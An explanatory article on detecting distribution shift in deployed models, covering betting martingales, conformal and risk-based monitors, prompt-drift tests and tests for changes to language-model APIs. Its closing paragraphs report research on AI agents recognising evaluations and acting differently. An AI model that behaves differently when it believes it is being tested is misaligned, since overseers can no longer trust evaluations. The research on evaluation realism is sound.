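CUSUM requires the operator to know p and specify q, which is feasible for the share of images that are dim but not for whole photographs. It will also raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Statisticians therefore describe it by its average run length (the average time to a false alarm) and its average detection delay.

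### Tests by betting

Newer methods can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen level α. In these methods, an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the data have shifted. Each bet must be fair if the data have not shifted, meaning that the bettor's expected wealth after the bet equals their wealth before it, whatever happened earlier. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

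For the road camera, one fair bet doubles the wealth after a dim image and multiplies it by 0.75 after any other. If 20% of images are dim, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. A run of eight images might go as follows:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wealth | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 | 36 |

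The wealth passes 20 at the eighth image, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The operator may check the wealth after every image and stop at any time, for any reason based on the data so far. Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, gives a short proof. Suppose the operator stops when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or after N images if it never does. Because every bet is fair given the past, no stopping rule can raise the expected final wealth above 1. Wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever there is an alarm, so

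1 ≥ E[final wealth] ≥ (1/α) · P(alarm within N images)

The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α. This bound holds for every N, so it also holds for a monitor that runs forever. The result is called Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville's 1939 work.

The false-alarm guarantee still depends on the images being independent. If a dim image makes the next one more likely to be dim, a bettor could profit from that pattern even without a shift, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

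The size of the bets determines how fast the wealth grows. If the share of dim images rises to 60%, the wealth from the bet above typically reaches 20 after about ten images. If the share rises only to 25%, the same bet loses money. A smaller bet, with multipliers of 1.25 and 0.9375, then reaches 20 after about 400 images. A bettor can split the starting money equally between the two bets. The combination is still fair, and it takes only about 500 images to reach 20 under the small shift.

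Wealth also shrinks during a long period without a shift, which delays detection. After 100 normal images, the bolder bet typically leaves about 0.0001, and a rise to 60% then takes 40 images to detect instead of ten. CUSUM avoids this delay. Its increments are the logarithms of the betting multipliers, and it in effect resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

*WATCH* uses a related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, in which a new bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth at every time step. The monitor raises an alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches a threshold c. Without a shift, their expected combined wealth grows by 1 per step, so the average time to a false alarm is at least c steps. Adding new bettors speeds up the detection of late shifts, but the procedure no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

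### A running tally of predicted classes

IQT Labs, a research group at the US non-profit investor In-Q-Tel, built a simple continuous monitor that tallies how often a classifier predicts each class. It computes a score that rises as the tally departs from the class proportions in the training data, making it a sequential method similar to black box shift detection. The group tested it on MNIST digits after removing some of the zeros, and measured how often the score passed various thresholds within the first 1,000 digits. The group describes the method as "far from the state of the art" but reports that it can detect label shift.

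An operator would have to set the threshold by trial on unshifted data. Betting on the same predictions gives a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. If 10% of a digit classifier's predictions are normally zeros, one fair bet halves the wealth after each predicted zero and multiplies it by 1.056 after any other digit. If the classifier stops predicting zeros, the wealth passes 20 times its starting value after 56 digits.

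### Sequential two-sample tests

The bets so far require the exact reference distribution. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, remove that requirement by pairing each new deployment input Y_t with a reference input X_t. Before seeing the pair, the bettor uses earlier pairs to choose a function g_t, with values between −½ and ½, and a stake λ_t. The wealth then becomes

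K_t = K_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t (g_t(X_t) − g_t(Y_t)))

If nothing has shifted, X_t and Y_t are interchangeable and the difference is zero on average, so the bet is fair however badly the bettor chose g_t and λ_t. A bad choice delays detection but doesn't cause false alarms.

Suppose g is −½ for dim images and ½ for all others, and the stake is ½. The wealth grows by 50% when only the deployment image is dim, falls by 50% when only the reference image is dim, and otherwise stays the same. If the share of dim images has risen from 20% to 60%, these outcomes have probabilities of 48%, 8% and 44%, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 22 pairs.

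For complex inputs, Shekhar and Ramdas learn g_t from the data, for example as the function that best separates the two samples according to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The test needs no permutations and generally detects larger shifts with fewer samples. When the difference is small compared with the random variation, halving the difference roughly quadruples the expected number of pairs needed to detect it.

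A domain classifier can also place the bets. In the version by Ramdas, the classifier estimates the probability η(x) that an input came from the reference data, and the wealth is multiplied by

4 · η(X_t) · (1 − η(Y_t))

If nothing has shifted and a is the average of η, the expected multiplier is 4a(1 − a), which is at most 1. Once a pair has been used for a bet, the classifier can train on it, so every input is used for both testing and training. An ordinary classifier two-sample test has to split the data between the two.

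Ramdas proves that the best possible growth rate of log-wealth per pair is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For the rise from 20% to 60%, wealth growing at this rate reaches 20 after about 17 pairs. If reference images are far more plentiful than deployment images, the best rate brings wealth to 20 after about eight deployment images. Ramdas constructs a single procedure that approaches the best rate for any two distributions and any ratio of sample sizes. This result applies to long runs, and in some of the paper's experiments the earlier MMD test stopped sooner.

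### Conformal test martingales

Vovk and colleagues developed a test that needs no separate stream of reference inputs. It compares each new example with the ones before it:

1. **Score the example.** The score measures how strange it is, for instance by the size of the model's error.
2. **Compute a conformal p-value.** This is the share of all scores so far that are higher than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data have not shifted, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
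3. **Bet on small p-values.** One fair bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p.

If the next four p-values are 0.15, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, the wealth becomes 1.35 × 1.45 × 1.20 × 1.40 = 3.3. Because each bet is fair, the wealth is a martingale, which gives the method its name.

Comparing new examples with earlier ones can miss a shift, because shifted data gradually become part of the baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a jump in one class's share from 25% to 75%, which lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. If the shift was present from the first example, the martingales could not detect it, since all the data came from the same distribution. Even when 100 unshifted examples came before the shift, only a small fraction of 50 runs raised an alarm. Gradual drifts were also hard to detect, and the martingales behaved similarly whether or not the drift harmed accuracy.

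### WATCH: allowing for harmless shifts

An ordinary conformal martingale can also raise an alarm for a mild, harmless covariate shift. *WATCH* gives more weight to earlier examples that resemble the current inputs. It uses a classifier to estimate the density ratio q(x)/p(x) and weights each earlier score by that ratio when computing the p-value. If the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the estimated ratio is correct, the p-values remain uniformly distributed.

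A second martingale monitors the inputs alone. When it detects a change, the main martingale begins to adapt. The combination also helps to find the cause:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift to which the method can adapt |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The last diagnosis is the least certain, because the input martingale may have missed a covariate shift. The main martingale also needs the true label of each example, since its score depends on the model's error.

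In tests on CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm when fewer than half of the images were slightly brighter. The weighted martingale raised no alarm until 70% of the images had the strongest change in brightness.

*WATCH* also compared its delay in detecting concept shift with the delays of methods that track the model's errors directly. The next table gives the average number of examples before an alarm. Methods in the first two columns had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while those in the last three had an average run length of 20,000.

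| Data | *WATCH* | Error tracking | *WATCH* with restarts | Error tracking with restarts | The same, in batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 | 197 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 | 241 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 | 289 |

The martingale was more than three times as fast without restarts, but its advantage was small or absent on two of the datasets once both methods could restart. These results seem to contradict the poor detection that Podkopaev and Ramdas found, probably because *WATCH* used a large sample of unshifted data for comparison, while the earlier simulations used 100 examples or none. An operator with plenty of labelled reference data is closer to the situation in *WATCH*.

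The original theory in *WATCH* omitted a necessary assumption, that each new example may depend on which values came before but not on their order. A later version of the paper added this assumption, and the correction does not affect the reported experiments.

### Tracking the error itself

An operator who receives labels, even late, can tie the alarm to the model's errors instead of its inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas call the average loss the *risk*, which for a classifier can be its error rate. From reference data they compute an upper bound U on the original risk. As deployment labels arrive, they update a lower bound L_t on the average risk since deployment, built so that it holds at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when

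L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase the operator is willing to tolerate. If the two bounds fail with probability at most 2.5% each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it can detect pure concept shift.

Suppose the road camera's classifier has an error rate of 10% on 1,000 reference images, with an upper bound of 12.5% on the true rate, and the operator tolerates an increase of five percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm once there is strong enough evidence that the average error rate exceeds 17.5%. A lasting rise to 16% exceeds the tolerance but would probably never trigger an alarm, because the reference sample is too small to estimate the original rate precisely. More reference labels would narrow the gap between the 15% the operator tolerates and the 17.5% alarm threshold.

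Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on corrupted MNIST digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Only one of the three corruptions, shifting and distorting the digits, consistently triggered an alarm, although it looked the least harmful to people. They also monitored how often a model's set of plausible labels missed the true label on CIFAR-10 photographs with three levels of fog. Only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

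Averaging since deployment makes the monitor slow to detect a late failure. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 images and then jumps to 30%, the average does not pass 15% until another 333 images have arrived, even before allowing for uncertainty. The monitor can instead start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ, but the computation grows with the square of the number of inputs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies change detection to the same problem and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

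### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

Labelling every input is often too expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by having a second model label the remaining inputs. At each step, the method estimates the risk from N unlabelled and n labelled inputs:

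R̂ = (η/N) Σ_unlabelled ℓ(f(x), ỹ) + (1/n) Σ_labelled [ℓ(f(x), y) − η ℓ(f(x), ỹ)]

Here ℓ is the loss, f is the deployed model, y is a true label and ỹ is a predicted label. The first term is the risk computed from the predicted labels, and the second corrects their bias. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the predicted labels.

For example, let η = 1, and suppose the classifier's error rate, measured against the second model's labels, is 12% on the unlabelled images and 14% on the labelled images. Its error rate on the labelled images is 20% when measured against the true labels. The estimated error rate is then 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%.

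This estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the second model is, and the limit on false alarms still holds. But the labelled inputs must be a random sample of current inputs. If a hospital confirmed diagnoses only for patients its model flagged, the correction would be wrong for everyone else.

Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, and allowed a false alarm probability of 25%, far more than the usual 5%. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the true average risk passed the limit at step 600. The method that combined labelled and unlabelled inputs raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method without any deployment labels raised no alarm. When the deployed model supplied its own predicted labels and the monitor tracked a squared loss, the alarms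 came at about steps 760 and 790.

They also monitored a small language model that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with predicted labels and step 530 without them. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with the strongest. In a separate test without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its target of 15%.

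The savings are modest. In the first image experiment, the combined method shortened the delay after the limit was passed from 200 steps to 160, which saved 40 labels. Predicted labels reduce the random variation in the estimate, but they also widen its possible range, which the bounds must allow for. If the second model is uninformative, the combined method can be slower than using the true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η using the previous 60 steps, relying less on the predictions when they track the true loss poorly.

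### Ignoring expected changes

Some changes in the inputs are so predictable that operators don't want alarms for them. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a wildlife camera that photographs wolves and owls at night. A window of night-time pictures differs from reference data that include daytime pictures, but nothing is wrong. An owl in a daytime window, however, would be unusual.

In their method, the operator names a *context* that may change, such as the time of day, and the test checks whether the inputs differ from reference inputs in the same context. Suppose a third of the road camera's reference images were taken at night and the rest during the day. If 50% of the night images and 5% of the day images are dim, then 20% are dim overall. An ordinary test, which compares new images with the whole reference set, raises an alarm every night. It also misses a daytime fault that raises the share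 of dim images from 5% to 20%, because 20% matches the overall reference share. Comparing day with day and night with night avoids both mistakes.

For contexts that vary continuously, such as temperature, Cobb and Van Looveren use a version of MMD that gives weight only to pairs of inputs with similar contexts. They average the result over contexts that occur in the deployment window. An ordinary permutation test would mix day and night images, so they train a classifier to estimate the probability that an input in a given context comes from deployment, and use those probabilities to reassign the sample labels.

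In simulations where only the context changed, ordinary two-sample tests raised far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept its false alarm rate close to the chosen level. Another experiment used ImageNet photographs in six broad groups, with the model's predictions as the context so that a change in how often each group appeared would not count as drift. The context-aware test was more powerful than ordinary MMD when the content of only one or two groups changed, and the two performed equally well when three or more did.

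The reference data must cover every context that occurs in deployment. If it includes no snowy days, for example, the monitor has nothing to compare the first snowfall with. The choice of context also determines which changes the monitor ignores. A clinic that treats the predicted disease as context would receive no alarm when an outbreak makes that disease more common.

The context-aware test still examines one window at a time, so repeating it every day raises the false alarm rate. An operator could combine its idea with betting by pairing each deployment image with a reference image from the same hour. If only the time of day has changed, the two images in each pair are interchangeable, which is the condition Shekhar and Ramdas need for a fair bet.

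### What an alarm should trigger

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an alarm may lead an operator to stop using the model and retrain or fine-tune it. Both steps are expensive, and retraining can make matters worse if the cause is a broken sensor. A cheaper sequence is to investigate first:

1. **Inspect the inputs.** The operator checks for software updates, missing values, changed units and new equipment, and looks at the inputs that differ most from the reference data. If the cause is a fault, repairing it may be all that is needed.
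2. **Label a random sample of recent inputs.** These labels show whether accuracy has fallen, which labels for only the most unusual inputs would not.
3. **Fall back if errors are costly.** People, a simpler rule or an earlier model can take over some or all of the decisions. For a model that reads cancer scans, this step should come before the labels arrive.
4. **Retrain if the harm is real and likely to last.** After a concept shift, the new training data need new labels, because the old ones describe a relation that no longer holds. If only the class proportions have changed, adjusting the model's scores may be enough.

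Operators can also respond in stages, because Ville's inequality applies to every level of wealth. If nothing has shifted, a betting monitor has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 5, a 5% chance of reaching 20 and a 1% chance of reaching 100. They might inspect the inputs at 5, order labels at 20 and switch to the fallback at 100.

After retraining, the operator should restart the monitor with new reference data that were not used in training. With the old reference data, the monitor will keep raising alarms about a shift to which the model has already adapted.

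## Detecting shift around deployed language models

The detectors described so far compare deployment data with reference data held out from training, which is rarely possible for a language model. Its training text is vast, and developers often keep it secret. Most of that text also differs from the prompts users send, so a comparison would show a difference from the first day of deployment. A language model also has no fixed list of classes to count, and it may translate a letter, repair a program and summarise a contract within a minute.

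The prompts that users send to a deployed language model and the way the model responds to them can change separately. If x is a prompt and y is the model's response, the first is a change in p(x) and the second is a change in p(y|x). Because y is the model's response rather than the correct answer, a change in p(y|x) means that the model has changed. A company that uses another firm's model through an API may face both changes, and each requires its own test.

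### Choosing the reference sample

The operator can compare current prompts with earlier traffic to see whether people have begun to use the system differently. Comparing them with an evaluation set, the prompts on which developers tested the model, helps the operator judge whether the test results apply to current use.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured how much real prompts vary using WildChat, a million queries people sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. Its main measure, MAUVE, groups prompts by meaning and compares how common each group is in two samples. Random samples of 1,000 prompts scored 0.96, where 1 means no difference.

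They also fine-tuned small open models on prompts from one period, user group or place. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on prompts that matched the evaluation prompts.

| Samples differ in | MAUVE | Mismatched model loses | Mismatched model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The size of the shift did not predict the harm well. User groups differed slightly less than time periods did, but models mismatched by user group lost about twice as often as those mismatched by time period, possibly because the matched models for later periods were also trained on the earlier prompts and so were more similar to the mismatched ones. The loss rates compare two models with different training, so they do not show that a deployed model's answers got worse.

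A few automated users can also dominate a reference sample. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found a large increase in automated activity after September 2024 in a bigger version of WildChat. Prompts built from templates made up 39% of that dataset, and the ten most common templates accounted for over 15%. The study excluded the later data from its main analysis. An operator who wants to know how people's requests have changed should likewise separate out the templated prompts first.

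### Testing prompts for drift

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether customers are asking its assistant new kinds of questions.

1. **Draw comparable samples.** The operator takes 500 prompts from an earlier month and 500 from this week, with at most one per user or template. Many prompts from one script would cause false alarms, as near-identical frames from a road camera do.
2. **Embed the text.** An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, placing prompts with similar meanings close together. Both samples need the same version of this model, because an upgrade would look like drift.
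3. **Compare the samples.** The operator runs maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or a domain classifier on the vectors.
4. **Read the most foreign prompts.** The operator sorts this week's prompts by the domain classifier's score and reads the top 20. If most of them mention a product recall, the cause is clear.

People can find out whether the new prompts cause worse answers by checking a few responses and having a language model grade the rest, as in prediction-powered monitoring.

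Reading prompts can reveal things that a distance measure does not. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts for each row of their table and found that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, while heavy users often repeated templates. One of the prompts from Paris was in French, although they had restricted their data to English.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested drift detectors on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. MMD detected the shift in all 120 test streams when applied to the classifiers' internal embeddings in windows of 100 prompts. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10%, based on only 30 unshifted windows per classifier. These shifts were easy to detect because mostly harmful prompts replaced harmless ones and every window tested after the change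 contained only new prompts.

Leong also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on the classifiers' scores, and its results show two problems that a real monitor would face:

- **Varied but harmless traffic.** The false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample brought the rate down to 2.6%.
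- **Shifts that affect few prompts.** In a simulation with windows of 100, the KS test reached 80% power only when at least 20% of prompts had shifted. CUSUM managed this with 4%, but took about 930 prompts. On the varied traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

Large windows help detect small shifts, but MMD then needs a lot of memory. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that needs less memory. The test pools both samples and counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is also a reference point. With 500 prompts in each sample and no shift, the expected count is 500 × 499/999, or about 250. A much higher count means the samples occupy different regions. The test handled samples for which MMD ran out of memory on the same hardware. The paper's text experiments used machine-written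 passages and false statements by language models, so the test's power on user traffic is unknown.

Like other label-free tests, these miss pure concept shift. For example, an election can change the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" without changing the prompt.

### Testing whether the model has changed

A user can test the model separately by sending it the same prompts at different times. This keeps p(x) fixed, so a systematic change in the responses must come from the model or the system that runs it. Providers may fine-tune a model, change its hidden instructions or quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save money).

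Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test on responses. The reference responses come from the published weights of an open model, or from the same API at an earlier date. The test uses MMD with a simple kernel:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = 1[x = x′] · Σ_i 1[y_i = y′_i]

Here y_i is the response's i-th token, a word or part of a word. The kernel counts the positions where two responses to the same prompt have matching tokens, and is zero for responses to different prompts. If every word is one token, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the mat" match at five positions. "The cat sat on the mat" and "the old cat sat on the mat" match only at the first position, because adding "old" moves every later word.

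The kernel in effect compares how often each token occurs at each position. If a model's answers changed from half "red car" and half "blue van" to half "red van" and half "blue car", the test would miss the change however much data it had. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can detect every difference had less power in small samples.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at α = 0.05 against models that were quantised or watermarked (altered to leave a detectable statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker when the only change was storing the weights as 16-bit numbers. It detected a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

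Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine companies. At α = 0.01, 11 endpoints differed from Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Some differed from the published model as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

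This test can raise an alarm even when the answers have not become worse. On coding problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

Later methods use other features of the responses. *You've Changed* (2025) runs KS tests on properties such as word count and the share of long words. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that checks where the API's output ranks by the probabilities a trusted local copy of the model assigns, so the test can't be used on a model whose weights are secret.

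Hourly monitoring requires something cheaper. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens as well as the token chosen. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one token. They average each token's log probability over the responses, because the values fluctuate between identical requests. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between two periods:

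S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − ā′_i|

where n is the number of tokens observed and ā_i and ā′_i are the averages for token i. A permutation test supplies the p-value.

This method had an AUROC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five models, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Some alterations were as small as one step of fine-tuning, far smaller than most changes in the earlier simulations. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

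Monitoring 189 endpoints for over four months revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. No provider has confirmed any of these changes. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier changes; two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

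*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model using only its output tokens. At temperature zero, a model picks its most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two or more tokens are almost tied for most likely, and the output varies. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, which changes how often each token appears.

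Suppose an unchanged model returns each of two tokens half the time. Three responses to one prompt will all agree with probability 2 × (½)³ = 25%, so a test that used a single prompt would give many false alarms. The method uses five prompts with three responses each. If the prompts are independent, the responses agree on all five with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. On altered versions of nine models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best version of the test by Gao and colleagues reached 0.88 for $67.

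Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. The same paper cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If 16% of requests went to faulty servers that always returned one of two equally likely tokens, that token's share would rise only from 50% to 58%. Detecting this rise with 80% power at α = 0.05 would take about 240 responses to one prompt, even if the original share were known exactly.

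### Evaluation prompts and real traffic

An evaluation score is an average over the prompts in the evaluation set. If real traffic contains a larger share of requests that the model handles badly, the model will perform worse in deployment than it did in the evaluation, just as the road camera's accuracy fell when dim images became more common. The operator can correct the score by reweighting the results to match real traffic, but only for kinds of request that the evaluation set contains.

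*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft measures this gap in office software with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent Microsoft's developers from reading most prompts, so a language model inside the protected system labels each request by properties such as intent, tone and desired format. Only the labels leave that system.

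For each property, the method computes the Jensen–Shannon distance d between the label frequencies P in real traffic and O in the evaluation set. This distance runs from 0 to 1. The method then compares it with the average distance after randomly reassigning the evaluation frequencies to different labels:

alignment = max(0, 1 − d(P, O) / average d(P, shuffled O))

Suppose 60% of real requests ask for a new document, 30% for edits and 10% for a summary, while the shares in the evaluation set are 30%, 60% and 10%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.271 and the shuffled average is 0.336, so the alignment is 0.19. The overall score is a weighted average across properties, with less weight given to properties that overlap.

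Developers wrote a test set by hand to evaluate an assistant at creating Excel files. The set's overall alignment with one week of traffic in April 2026 was 0.284, compared with 0.917 for a synthetic set designed to match that traffic. On a five-point scale, a language model grader gave the assistant 4.29 for accuracy on the developers' set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the developers' set had apparently overstated the assistant's accuracy.

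Some of that drop may come from the synthetic wording rather than the mix of requests. Levit and colleagues used a language model as a domain classifier, without training it for the task, by asking it to distinguish 100 synthetic requests from 100 human ones. Its accuracy was 54%, which is consistent with chance, but rose to 65%, too high to be explained by chance, when the prompt included hints about typical signs of synthetic text. The alignment score also cannot detect differences outside the labeled properties.

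An AI agent may also recognise that it is being evaluated and act differently. *ShutdownMod* (2026) used two language models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. At the chosen threshold, the judges correctly identified 90.0% of the evaluation transcripts and 91.8% of the real ones. By the bound on balanced accuracy given earlier, the total variation distance between the two collections is at least about 0.82. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the threshold was chosen on the same transcripts. The judges gave real transcripts an average score of 0.807 for looking like an evaluation, so a threshold of 0.5 would have misclassified most of them.

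Such figures depend on which transcripts researchers collect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) contains 413 evaluation transcripts, 76% of them chats, and 333 real ones, 56% of them chats. The rest show agents at work. Guessing "evaluation" for every chat and "real" for everything else would give a balanced accuracy of 60% without considering the content. Real transcripts are also hard to obtain. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used about 3,000 transcripts that only four research fellows donated from their own work with the coding agent Claude Code.

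A test can still be informative even if the model can recognise it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If an odd request makes a model suspect a test, the same request would probably do so in real use, so the evaluation remains representative. An invented company with an empty mailbox, however, may cause suspicion only in the test. Comparing transcripts of the same tasks in testing and in real use helps isolate the effect of the environment.
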